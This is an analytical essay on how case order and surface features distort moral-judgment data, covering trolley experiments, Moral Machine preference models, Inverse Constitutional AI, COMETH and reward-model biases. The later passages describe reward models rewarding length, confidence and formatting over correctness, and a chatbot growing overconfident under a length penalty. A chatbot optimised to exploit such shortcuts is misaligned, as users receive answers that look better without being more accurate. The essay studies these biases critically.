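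The clearest result came from varying how many people the push saved. When it saved nobody, people condemned the push, but their approval of the switch case stayed close to normal (4.26, against 4.40 for people who saw the switch case alone). When the push saved three people, approval of the switch case fell significantly. It also fell when the push saved 100, though by less, probably because more people approved of that push. A shocking killing in an earlier story therefore affects the next verdict only if it also trades one life for others.

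A story with a different plot, about a doctor who could take a healthy person's organs to save three patients, also lowered approval of the switch case when it came first, though less than the footbridge case did. People who only read the story were affected as much as those who judged it. This counts against one popular explanation, that people adjust their second answer to look consistent with their first, although those who only read the story may have judged it silently.

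Wiegmann and Okan suggest that a shared setting makes the influence stronger, which fits the results from the five-case battery. There, each story differed only slightly from the one before, and ratings of the side-track case dropped by 0.95 standard deviations. In two of their later experiments, where the footbridge case came immediately before the switch case, the drops were about 0.6 and 0.75. Matching stories closely, the standard way to isolate one moral feature, may therefore make order effects worse. But these comparisons are between separate experiments, none of which varied the similarity of the stories while keeping everything else the same.

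Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) found in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* that people who considered the switch and footbridge cases together gave more consistent answers than people who saw them separately. A study that shows the cases side by side will therefore give less support to a rule that treats them differently.

*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five experiments in which 1,023 people, mostly laypeople, judged pairs of life-or-death legal cases. In one pair, participants acted as judges and decided whether to allow a hospital patient to end his life there so that doctors could use his organs to save two other people. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. In small pilot tests, 82% of people approved the first request and 42% approved the second.

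The effects were again asymmetric. Order changed verdicts on one case in a pair but had little effect on verdicts on the other. In some pairs, the verdict moved away from the verdict on the earlier case, which a wish to be consistent cannot explain. The first case might instead draw attention to a fact that people would otherwise overlook in the second, which could move verdicts in either direction. But the researchers did not produce the same effect when they made the relevant facts more prominent by other means. Anyone building a battery therefore can't safely assume which way an earlier case will push a later one.

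### Do people's principles move too?

Order could also affect the general principles that people state. At the end of their 2012 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using one person's death as a means to save several others is better than, worse than, or the same as causing the death as a side effect. Anyone who answers "worse" accepts the central claim of the doctrine of double effect. Among philosophers who had seen the switch case before the push, 62% answered "worse", compared with 46% of those who had seen the push first (p = 0.02).

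Schwitzgebel and Cushman had also varied the order of a pair of cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who either kills someone or gets home safely. When both pairs appeared in the order that encourages people to distinguish between cases, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both appeared in the opposite order. The shift was nearly as large among those with a doctorate and a specialism or competence in ethics, from 62% to 29%. All of them had read every case before answering, so the difference cannot come from what they knew about the cases.

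Schwitzgebel thinks order shaped the philosophers' verdicts and that some of them then chose a principle to fit. If so, we can't check a rule derived from people's verdicts by asking for their principles, since the order of the cases may have influenced both. Order also shifted philosophers' views on whether luck should affect punishment, but not their views on whether killing is worse than letting die. Among non-philosophers, the order of the trolley cases did not produce the predicted change in support for double effect.

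The effect on the doctrine did not appear in the 2015 experiment, where 59% of philosophers endorsed it when the switch case came first and 62% when it came second. The confidence interval ruled out a shift as large as the original 16 points. But the 2015 experiment differed from the original in several ways. Half of the participants saw the trap door instead of the push, half had to reflect before answering, and everyone answered the questions about disease or nuclear accidents before the one about principles. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones without already knowing about this line of research, which is too few to settle the matter. The effect of order on verdicts is well established, but the evidence that order affects which principles people endorse comes mainly from one experiment.

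The 2015 data do contain a different effect on principles, one that bears directly on surface confounds. Participants had seen the switch case paired with either the push or the trap door. In both, the death is a means, so which one participants saw should not affect their opinion of double effect. Among non-philosopher academics, 60% of those who had seen the push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had seen the trap door (p = 0.005). The push makes the difference between the two cases feel larger, and some people apparently explained the larger difference with a principle that has nothing to do with pushing. Philosophers differed in the same direction, 63% against 57%, but that difference could easily be chance.

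## What do preference models trained on these choices learn?

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, some people seem to have reacted to pushing but explained their reaction with a principle about using a death as a means. Fitting a statistical model to choices can lead to the same kind of error. The Moral Machine is a good place to look for it because several teams have fitted models to its choices and described the resulting numbers as values or principles.

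### From weights to probabilities

The simplest of these models gives each of the 20 characters a number, called a weight or utility, and adds up the numbers on each side:

value of a side = sum of (weight × number of characters of that type)

It then turns the difference between the two values into a probability:

chance of saving the left side = 1 / (1 + e^−(left value − right value))

The model gives a side a 50% chance of being chosen when both sides have equal values, 73% when its value is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Logistic regression fits the model by finding the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A rule such as "don't swerve" can be added as a term that changes a side's value whenever the rule applies.

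Researchers often treat the weights as a record of what people care about. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a study of collective decision-making, fits 24 weights to each of 137 countries' Moral Machine choices. Each country then counts as one voter, and its weights determine which policies it approves. The study leaves out countries whose model predicts fewer than half of the choices it was fitted to, but a model that guessed at random would pass that test about half the time.

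### A car that votes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed using such models to decide what the car does in a crash. They fitted a separate model to the choices of each of 1,303,778 visitors, 18,254,285 choices in all, and averaged the weights into a single model. The car would pick the outcome with the highest value under that model. They proved that, for this type of model, every voting rule that meets a few mild conditions would accept the same outcome.

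Each visitor's model has 23 weights, one per feature, but the average visitor made only 14 choices, too few to determine them. One feature, the total number of characters, is the sum of the 20 character counts, so even unlimited data could not separate its weight from theirs. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 choices may be too few, and they expect much of the error to cancel out when they average over visitors. Averaging cancels random errors but not errors that all visitors share, such as an apparent preference that arises because they had to choose.

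When there are two outcomes to choose between, the system's reported accuracy is 98.2%, meaning that the averaged model picks the same winner as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that they could not compare the model or the simulated vote with people's actual collective choice, because nobody knows which outcome 1.3 million people would have voted for in a given dilemma.

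Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) had few choices from each person, so in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* they assumed that people's weights vary around an average for their group, such as their country. The model can then use other Danes' choices to fill gaps in one Dane's answers. They also replaced the 20 characters with more abstract features, so that a female doctor counts as "female" plus "doctor", and called the weights on these features "moral principles". After being fitted to each person's first eight choices, the model predicted the other five more accurately than three simpler models did.

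Kim and colleagues reason that someone who saves a female doctor instead of a man does so partly because they value doctors. But someone who uses occupation only as a tie-breaker might make the same choice. Testing on the remaining five choices cannot distinguish these two people, because the site built all thirteen dilemmas by the same rules.

Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, questioned the data because visitors may not have taken an online game seriously. Sivill also questioned the assumption that weights follow a bell curve, which leaves little room for extreme views. Refitted to choices people made while driving a car in virtual reality, the model predicted 82% of them. That is encouraging for the method, but these were again forced choices between two lanes.

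### Correcting a simple model with a complicated one

Researchers chose the features of all these models in advance. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) presents a way to find the features they left out. It uses the 15,226,477 choices in which the car is empty and both groups are pedestrians. Its baseline model has a weight for each character, a penalty for a side that the car can save only by swerving, and a penalty for a side that is crossing illegally.

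The usual way to improve a model is to look at its largest errors. In a very large dataset this works badly, because the largest errors mostly reflect noise. Agrawal and colleagues show that a model's average squared error against the data is the sum of two parts:

error against the data = error against people's true tendencies + variance of the noise

Only the first part is worth correcting. To estimate people's true tendencies, the researchers trained a neural network on the same choices. The network has three layers of 32 units and receives only the characters on each side, the car's position and the crossing signals. It predicted worse than the simple models on small samples but better on large ones. The researchers then looked for dilemmas in which the simple model disagreed with the network, regardless of what the raw data showed. They call this scientific regret minimization, because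 it corrects only errors that the model could have avoided.

The baseline's largest error against the data shows why Agrawal and colleagues did not trust single dilemmas. The car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and the other group is a dog and three cats. Of the 649 people who answered, 99.4% chose to kill the humans, while the baseline predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. They found 44 similar dilemmas, each with the same kinds of people in the car's path, an equal number of pets on the other side and no crossing signals. In those, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans.

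They attribute the odd result to noise, but ordinary chance cannot explain it. If the true share were 17%, the standard error for 649 answers would be about 1.5 percentage points, so the observed 99.4% would be more than 50 standard errors away. A recording fault, or a program answering the same dilemma repeatedly, seems more likely. Another dilemma looks equally suspicious because none of 1,124 people chose to kill the group on the left, although the network predicted that 44% would.

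A researcher who started with the largest error would have had to explain an apparent preference for three cats over a girl. Comparing a dilemma with similar ones prevents that mistake, but it can also hide a real exception. If two rules disagree about only a few unusual dilemmas, a network that smooths over those dilemmas will hide the evidence needed to choose between the rules.

### Where the new principles came from

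The baseline disagreed most with the network about dilemmas in which a person was crossing illegally and a pet legally. An earlier version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), gives the example of a car heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, with a cat crossing legally on the other side. About 78% of visitors saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the baseline predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference between the weights it gave the woman and the cat.

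Agrawal and colleagues added a term for choices between humans and animals. Many of the next largest errors involved choices between old and young people. Both contrasts were among the six that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the dilemmas, so the researchers added terms for all six. The other four (sex, fitness, status and number) came from the experiment's design, not from the model's errors.

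In later rounds they added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and combinations of contrasts with crossing signals and the car's position. They measured accuracy on dilemmas that they had kept out of the training data:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swerving and legality only | 63.0% |
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Both (the baseline) | 75.6% |
| Baseline plus the six contrasts | 76.0% |
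| Plus finer contrasts | 76.4% |
| Plus two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| Plus three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Table of the majority answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is a generous upper limit because researchers built the table from the same answers that it predicts, so it is always right about a dilemma that only one person answered. The network's 76.8% is not a firm limit either. Zhang and colleagues later reached 78.9% on almost the same choices with a different network, although the comparison is loose because the two teams divided the data differently.

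All the additions together raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and the six contrasts account for 0.4 of that. With millions of choices, a gain of this size is certainly not due to chance, but it is weak evidence that the new terms describe what influenced people's choices.

### Principles, or the questions people answered?

Agrawal and colleagues call the six contrasts "deontological principles", meaning moral rules that hold independently of consequences. Some evidence supports this description. The site never told visitors about the contrasts, and the earlier version of the study suggests that people constructed them from the characters they saw. The network appears to have done the same, since with enough data a network given only the characters predicted choices as well as one also given the contrasts. So the contrasts capture a real regularity in the choices.

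The site's design could have produced the same regularity. Nearly every dilemma contrasted two groups along one of these six dimensions. Someone who sees three girls facing three old women can tell that the question is about age without having a principle about age. The network learned from the same dilemmas, so its agreement with the simple model cannot show which explanation is right.

The terms are also narrower than a principle. The original term for age applies only when age is the only difference between the groups, so it doesn't cover a choice of whether to save a girl and a dog or an old man and a cat. If people hold a principle of saving the young, it should affect that choice too. The single random dilemma in each session could test whether it does.

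Part of the gain may come from how the baseline adds up characters. If it weights a human 0.5 higher than a pet, the humans' predicted chance of being saved is 62% when one human faces one pet, but 88% when four humans face four pets. A term for "humans against animals" adds the same amount however many characters there are. It could therefore improve predictions just because people's preference for humans grows more slowly than the head count, even if they don't apply a separate rule that favors humans.

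Outside the dilemmas, visitors' slider answers agreed with their choices on species and number, so those two contrasts probably reflect preferences that people really hold. The final model of Agrawal and colleagues includes "male vs. female" among its principles, but that contrast seems less likely to reflect a real preference, because nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's survey preferred equal treatment.

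### What are a man and a dog worth?

The final model's weights show that such a model is hard to read as a list of values. A man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333. On these weights alone, people choosing whether a car kills a man or a dog would save the man about half the time. In a comparison model that Agrawal and colleagues fitted without the six contrasts, the man's weight was 0.692 and the dog's 0.152.

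The final model does predict that people save the man, but through other terms. Suppose the car is heading for him and there are no crossing signals:

| Term | Contribution to the man's side |
|---|---|
| Man's weight minus dog's weight | 0.006 |
| The car must swerve to save him | −0.427 |
| Humans against animals | 1.034 |
| Humans against animals, with the car heading for the humans | 0.828 |
| Total | 1.441 |

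A lead of 1.441 gives a probability of 81%, and 79% of visitors did save the man in this dilemma. The prediction is good, but how the model divides it among its terms is partly arbitrary. The model also has a term for the car heading for the animals, with a weight of −0.207. The car is always heading for one group or the other, so the general term for saving humans repeats information that the two specific terms already contain. Every prediction would stay the same if the general weight were 0, the weight for a car heading for humans were 1.862 and the weight for a car heading for animals were −1.241, but those weights would contain no general principle of saving humans.

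A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, probably decided between these versions. In the published weights, the general weight, 1.034, equals 0.828 minus −0.207, apart from rounding. The same relation holds for the other contrasts, such as more against fewer, where 0.800 equals 0.498 minus −0.302. A ridge penalty produces exactly this pattern when columns repeat each other, and the software that Agrawal and colleagues used applies one by default. The size of the "principle" therefore depends on a software setting as well as on people's choices.

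### What the new experiments confirmed

Searching a large dataset can turn up patterns that arose by chance, so Agrawal and colleagues ran three experiments with preregistered predictions and about 2,000 people. The experiments tested patterns from later rounds, not the six contrasts.

The first found that people protect criminals less than other humans. They saved criminals over dogs 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the dilemma, and other people over dogs 79% to 91% of the time. Moral Machine visitors had saved criminals over dogs only 37% to 56% of the time, so the direction of the effect replicated in new people better than its size did.

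The second experiment compared a child facing an old person with the same pair when an adult had joined each side. The researchers expected people to excuse a child for crossing illegally, but less so if an adult was with the child. Three of the four differences they predicted were significant. But in the supplementary table of their preprint, people saved the child's side more often when the adults were present. In one case, they saved it 71% of the time with the adults and 64% without them. The Moral Machine data show the reverse, with 52% and 64%. Either two column headings are swapped or the experiment contradicts the prediction. The significant results don't settle this, because the chi-squared test they used does not distinguish the two directions.

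In the third experiment, all eight predictions held. When there were no signals and the car was heading for a man instead of a woman, or for a large person instead of an athlete, people treated the pedestrian almost as if the crossing were illegal.

The researchers made these dilemmas with the Moral Machine's own design tool, and participants again chose between two options. The results are good evidence that some of the patterns recur when other people answer the same kind of question. Finding out whether the six contrasts are principles would require testing them in a different format, for instance with mixed groups or an option to treat both sides equally.

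Agrawal and colleagues argue that having a person turn the errors into features helps to keep out spurious ones. They cite a network that learned to recognise which hospital a medical image came from. In their own study, however, four of the first six features came from the person's knowledge of the experimental design. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) gives this step to a language model, which revises a simple model wherever the simple model's predictions differ from those of a large model of human behaviour. On a task of choosing between options with several attributes, the method was as accurate as the noise allowed. It has the same weakness if the large model has learned quirks of the task.

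### Length, confidence and bold type

Developers use almost the same formula to train chatbots. A reward model scores each response, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. Developers fit the reward model to pairs of responses in which a person or another model has picked the better one, then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. Nobody lists the features in advance, so the reward model can use anything that distinguishes the preferred responses, even if it has little to do with quality.

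Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. For each question they produced an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct answer, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. An older model had learned to reward length. It could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually preferred the wordy correct answer to the incorrect one. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference from the training data, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

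Length is not always a confound, because a longer answer can be more helpful. Fein and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of correctness by comparing versions of the same correct answer. They tested expressed confidence the same way. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in choosing it fell by 22.6% on average. They also found that the order of answers affected the scores.

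Other researchers have found similar shortcuts with different methods. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures reward models' preferences for bold type, exclamation marks, extra paragraphs and words copied from the question. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response with the same content but plainer formatting and tone, and counts how often the reward model changes its preference.

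The shortcuts are often visible in the preference data before anyone trains a model. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for shortcuts in a benchmark of human preferences, without a list of suspected ones to start from. Length, the number of list items and formatting marks helped to predict which response was preferred. Length was predictive even in a set of questions designed to be neutral, with an odds ratio of 2. In another set, the search found no shortcuts among 95 candidate features, which could mean that the set has none or that the search could not describe them.

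Correcting for one shortcut can create another. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a correction based only on length raised a reward model's accuracy on hard test items from 42% to 72%, but lowered it on easy items from 88% to 46%. Accuracy below 50% suggests that the correction reversed the preference for length instead of removing it. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues penalised length while training a small chatbot. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

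Lamparth and colleagues explain that many different reward functions fit the same preferences, however many pairs a developer collects. They also prove that no score on a fixed set of pairs can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response. To find out, a developer has to optimise a chatbot against the corrected reward model and check its new responses for several biases at once. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that the bias was gone.

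## What happens when a language model writes the principles?

A reward model stores what it has learned from people's choices as numbers that nobody can read as rules. Inverse Constitutional AI instead has a language model write the rules in English. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a list of principles, called a constitution, that developers give it. The inverse method starts from the judgments and looks for a short constitution that would lead a language model to make the same ones. A person can then read the constitution, notice a rule such as "choose the longer answer", and object to it.

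Researchers have used the method mainly on pairs of chatbot responses in which an annotator has picked the better one. It could process verdicts on moral cases the same way, so trolley stories can show how each stage might introduce a surface feature or lose the real reason for a verdict.

### Proposing rules from one pair

A language model first reads a single pair of responses and the annotator's choice between them, then suggests rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. It is told to look for differences in things like content, writing style and topic. One pair isn't enough to show which difference mattered. Given only the verdicts on the switch and the footbridge, for example, a model might suggest a rule about force, about using someone as a means, or about large men on bridges.

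Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, ran the method and got rules that fitted only the conversation they came from. One was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce). They point out that the later stages only filter the suggested rules and never rewrite them. If the model does not suggest the real reason at this stage, that reason cannot appear in the constitution.

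Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how narrow the rules can be. In one run on AlpacaEval, a collection of preferences between chatbot responses, the median rule in the constitution applied to about two of the 520 training pairs (0.4%). The rules' median accuracy was 100% on the training pairs they applied to, but 60% on new pairs. A rule that a model wrote to explain one pair will naturally fit that pair, so a perfect score on two pairs is hardly evidence that the rule generalizes.

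### Merging rules that sound alike

The method then converts each rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. It clusters rules with similar embeddings and keeps one rule at random from each cluster.

Suppose eight suggestions say Karl may not shove anyone to their death, and two say he may not use anyone's body to stop the train. Both rules come from stories about stopping a train with a body, so they could easily end up in one cluster. The random pick would then keep the shoving rule 80% of the time, dropping the other before it is tested. The two rules give different verdicts on the trap door, but this stage compares only their wording.

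Henneking and Beger chose the rule nearest the centre of the cluster instead of picking one at random. This should keep out oddities like the hot sauce. But the centre lies close to the most common wording, so in this example their version would almost always keep the rule about shoving.

Kostolansky (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a separate method with the same name, which clusters pairs of responses before a model writes any rules. The pairs clustered by conversation topic rather than by preference, and Kostolansky concluded that the method had failed to extract a constitution. Applied to moral vignettes, it would probably group the stories into trolleys, hospitals and lifeboats, and so split the evidence for a principle that applies to all three across clusters.

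### Testing and filtering

For each pair, a language model then records which response each remaining rule favours, or that the rule does not apply. By default, the method ranks rules by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

This score rewards rules that apply widely, even if they are often wrong. In one large collection of preferences, a rule favouring overly long responses applied to 97 of every 100 pairs and agreed with the annotators on 57% of those, for a score of about 14. A rule that captured a real reason but applied to only ten pairs, and was right about nine of them, would score 8.

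Testing is the main reason the constitution is predictive. When the method's developers skipped it and picked rules at random, the share of choices that the constitution reproduced fell on all four of their test sets, in one case from 87% to 52%. But the test only measures agreement with the verdicts. The rules about shoving and about means would get nearly the same votes on most batteries because so few cases are discordant. The last stage then removes rules that look like duplicates again.

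### Rules about length, lists and tone

The developers also used the method to search for biases. They generated 400 candidate rules from 1,000 pairs, picked out suspicious ones by hand, and tested those on about 13,000 pairs from three collections. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each rule agreed with the annotators, among pairs where it applied, with the percentage of pairs where it applied in brackets.

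| Prefer the response that… | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 52 (80) | 57 (97) | 58 (97) |
| uses a numbered list | 73 (12) | 62 (46) | 72 (18) |
| uses more formal language | 57 (7) | 53 (16) | 62 (5) |
| feels more casual and friendly | 44 (67) | 43 (61) | 41 (75) |
| contains redundant information | 45 (7) | 40 (13) | 35 (3) |

Numbered lists are the strongest cue where they occur, while length is a weak cue that is almost always available. Annotators tended to choose longer responses but rejected redundant ones, so length may partly reflect useful detail. The word "overly" probably comes from the method, because one of its two prompts for suggesting rules elicits bad traits. A model may therefore describe a preference for detailed answers as a preference for long-winded ones.

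Small samples made this worse. In half of the developers' runs on AlpacaEval, the constitution included a rule favouring verbose or redundant responses. In the run that best reproduced people's choices, the first rule was to prefer redundant information, but across the whole collection that rule was right less than half the time when it applied. The constitution came from only 65 pairs, so a rule that applies to 7% of pairs would cover about five of them. The large-scale test used a different model, which may explain part of the difference.

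The developers warn that several quite different constitutions can reproduce the same choices equally well, and they do not claim to have found the annotators' reasons. They also warn that the data may be biased even if no harmful rule is found.

### When the right answer is known

The developers also built 30 pairs from three rules of their own: prefer a story about a cat to one about a dog, one colour of T-shirt to another, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. A language model wrote the texts, so the preferred texts also shared whatever else that model tends to write about cats, colours and lemons.

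On average the constitutions reproduced 87% of the choices, but their rules often named features that accompanied the intended ones. One rule favoured the "calming and comforting qualities of blue", and another favoured a "humorous pet-owner interaction", although the instructions had asked for a funny story about either pet. The least accurate constitution, which still reproduced 73% of the choices, had no rule about colour and instead favoured responses about "stability and confidence in clothing choice".

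Henneking and Beger used known principles too. They took unsuitable responses from a safety dataset and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to follow one of five principles. The rewrite always counted as the preferred response, so anything characteristic of GPT-4o's writing was perfectly confounded with the principles. A constitution of unrelated rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, reproduced 62.5% of these preferences. Henneking and Beger suggest that the judging model was reluctant to choose harmful responses whatever the rules were.

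Their first revision raised accuracy on this dataset from 92% to 94%, but a language model rated its principles no closer to the true ones than before. Their more elaborate version, which writes one rule from three similar pairs, produced principles slightly closer to the true ones. On 500 real pairs, it reproduced 60.75% of the choices, compared with 60.65% for the original method and 56.6% for the unrelated rules.

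### Rewriting the weak rules

Clifford and colleagues tried a different fix, which they call ICAI+. It tests each new rule on up to 100 pairs and discards those that seldom apply or are right less than about 55% of the time. If rules are right between 55% and 65% of the time, the model rewrites them using examples of their successes and failures. Rules above 65% stay as they are.

The ICAI+ rules apply more widely and have more to do with the quality of the answer. The old method produced rules about hashtags and spacing, while ICAI+ produced one favouring correct and complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". But ICAI+ doesn't revise a rule based on a strong surface correlation. The numbered-list rule, at 73% on AlpacaEval, would be kept, while a real reason that predicts 60% of choices would be revised. One ICAI+ constitution still favours bullet points and numbered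 steps, with the justification that they are "for enhanced readability". Overall accuracy rose by one percentage point.

### One constitution, different verdicts

Even a good list of principles does not settle conflicts between them. Usually a language model reads the whole list and decides. Clifford and colleagues compared this with simpler methods, such as counting each applicable principle as one vote or following only the most accurate principle that applies. They used three collections of preferences and six language models.

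With the principles held fixed, the language model and the majority vote chose the same response 73% of the time. The language model matched people's choices 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the majority vote. Clifford and colleagues suspect that the language model fills gaps in the constitution with its own preferences, in which case some of its accuracy would not come from the principles. With the ICAI+ principles, agreement rose to 78% and the accuracy gap shrank to about one percentage point.

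This could affect moral principles too, as the trap door case shows. Suppose a constitution has principles to save the greater number, not to shove anyone, and not to use a death as a means. Dropping someone through a trap door saves more lives and involves no shoving, but it uses the death as a means, so the vote is one to one. In the version Clifford and colleagues used, ties go to whichever option comes first, so whether Karl may open the trap door would depend on the order of the options.

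Models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time. A single model asked twice gave the same answer 81% of the time, so inconsistency within a single model accounts for about two thirds of the disagreement between models. ICAI+ barely changed the figure.

The constitutions depend on the model that writes them. On the PRISM conversations, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini matched 65.7% and 66.0% of people's choices. DeepSeek's rules favoured responses that attend to relationships and show understanding of the user's concern. GPT-4o mini's favoured inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice, for instance about managing cash flow. Clifford and colleagues picked this example because the accuracies were so close, so it shows that such differences can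 occur, but not how often.

### Asking people why

All these methods are attempts to infer people's reasons from choices they didn't explain. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends collecting a short explanation with each choice and selecting the pairs whose answers will be most informative.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tested the value of explanations on simulated robot tasks that contained confounds. As the data increased from 200 to 2,000 choices per task, models that learned from choices alone improved only slightly before levelling off, because the extra choices reinforced their reliance on the confounded features. The method that also used people's reasons kept improving.

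*Beyond Preferences* (2026) applies the idea to constitutions. Its method, GCAI, derives principles from people's stated reasons and values, and the paper compares it with Inverse Constitutional AI re-run on the same data. The criteria for judging principles include moral grounding, fairness, generality and clarity. A principle can satisfy all of these without being the one the annotators followed.

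Explanations of moral verdicts call for more caution than explanations of a robot's mistakes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment suggested that people may react to pushing but explain their reaction with a principle about using someone as a means. If annotators do this, a language model will find the wrong principle in their explanations too.

### COMETH and the farmer's barn

*Morality is Contextual* introduces COMETH, a system that works on moral cases. Its 300 short stories cover six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect someone or something, lying to support someone, lying for self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. The 101 participants each judged 50 stories, so every story received about 17 verdicts of blame, neutral or support.

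For each act, the system groups the stories that drew similar verdicts. A language model then reads the groups and names five features for each group. Several stories in the group must share each feature, and the other groups must lack it. The language model marks which features each story has. A statistical model learns how much weight to give each feature when predicting a story's group, and uses the group to predict the most likely verdict.

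These instructions ask for anything that correlates with the verdict, whether or not it is a reason for the verdict. The prompts also forbid moral terms such as "justified" and "unfair", and two of the three ask for observable things such as participants, environment and tools. "He was entitled to defend his home" would break the rule against moral terms, while "late at night" follows all the instructions.

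In the worked example, the full text of the story is "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." The published shares of each verdict correspond to ten people supporting the farmer, four neutral and three blaming him. COMETH marks "Rural barn", "Late at night" and "Armed attacker" among the features present. The farmer is the only armed person in the story, although some participants may have imagined that the stranger had a weapon. The "Armed attacker" label may have come from one of the prompts, which gives "armed aggressor" as an example of a feature. A reader who saw the label would conclude that people were approving of self-defence against an armed man.

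The system put the story in the right group, but only by a small margin. Its published scores correspond to a probability of about 38% for that group and 28% for the next most likely one.

The researchers say that the marks match those a person would give, and illustrate this with two thefts. In one, a father steals food for his starving children. The model correctly marked the theft as meeting an urgent need and providing food for a family, but also marked it as happening during a disaster and involving neighbours, warehouses, a fruit stall, a cafeteria and winter essentials. In the other, a soldier takes rations from enemy camps to feed his platoon. The two stories share the marks for urgent need, a disaster, warehouses and winter essentials, but only urgent need has a clear basis in either text.

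*Morality is Contextual* presents the learned weights as an explanation of people's verdicts, and charts them for four of the six acts. Some look like real reasons. In the euthanasia stories, a feature called "explicit consent only" pushes a story toward a group that people mostly supported. Removing the weights lowered the system's average agreement with people to between 17% and 40%, depending on the model and prompt. But a weight on "armed attacker" describes people's reasons only if the model marks that feature correctly.

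### Is it twice as good as asking directly?

In the main comparison, COMETH's prediction matches the majority verdict about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models that judge the stories directly. The detailed table for direct prompting gives higher averages, from 31% to 64% depending on the model and the prompt, apparently because it counts invalid answers as correct. With one prompt, for example, it lists Llama 8B as matching people on 100% of the euthanasia stories, although none of the model's answers were in the required form. Subtracting the invalid answers brings the overall average to 30%, so the main comparison seems to count them as wrong.

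Much of the doubling therefore comes from smaller models that did not answer in the required form. Qwen 80B, the largest of the three models, always answered in that form. It matched people 44% to 46% of the time when it judged directly and 57% to 63% of the time as part of COMETH. That is a real improvement, but COMETH had learned from other people's verdicts on stories about the same act, and the directly prompted model had not.

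The researchers tested predictions in 25 rounds, each time holding out two of the 50 stories about an act. By their description, the language model had already written the features after reading all the stories, so the held-out stories had probably influenced the features. Some theft features, such as "Firewood from neighbor" and "Bicycle for transport", read like descriptions of a single story.

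COMETH has not been tested on a new family of stories. It handles each act separately, and the held-out stories always come from the same set of 50. The stories are also worded alike. Grouping them by their original sentences recovered the six acts almost perfectly, and more accurately than grouping them by the language model's summaries. The researchers attribute this to the stories' uniform language and acknowledge that the system works best on stories with a consistent structure.

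### Has anyone planted a confound?

Nobody appears to have planted a confound in a set of moral cases and then run Inverse Constitutional AI, COMETH or a similar system on it. The cat and ice-cream experiment used chatbot responses with planted preferences, and the robot experiments used physical tasks with planted confounds.

COMETH came closest for moral cases, because its stories were written to include certain contextual elements, which could be used in place of the language model's features. The table shows how often each set of features led to the majority verdict. The middle column gives the range across three models and three prompts.

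| Act | Language model's features | Writers' own features |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 62–78% | 90% |
| Killing to protect | 82–94% | 44% |
| Lying for self-interest | 22–38% | 20% |
| Lying to support someone | 20–50% | 32% |
| Stealing | 76–90% | 74% |
| Illegal protest | 34–56% | 94% |

The writers' features and the language model's both average 59%, but they do well on different acts. In the protest stories, the model's features left out elements that the writers had put in and that predicted people's verdicts very well. In the stories about killing to protect, the model's features predicted verdicts far better than the writers' did. The model's features may capture a reason that the writers had not recorded, or they may describe details that happened to go with the verdicts in those 50 stories. To tell which, researchers would need stories in which they had deliberately tied an irrelevant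 detail, such as the time of day, to a morally important one.

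## Do surface features move language models' own verdicts?

Language models now take part in every stage of this research, so a surface feature that changes a model's answers can also affect the data. Models propose and apply rules, as in Inverse Constitutional AI, and they also write and select cases. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for bias toward inaction using about 660 short dilemmas, each written in two versions by GPT-5. GPT-4.1 mini then answered them in the roles of five moral philosophers, and the researchers kept the 218 dilemmas on which at least two of the five consistently favoured opposite outcomes.

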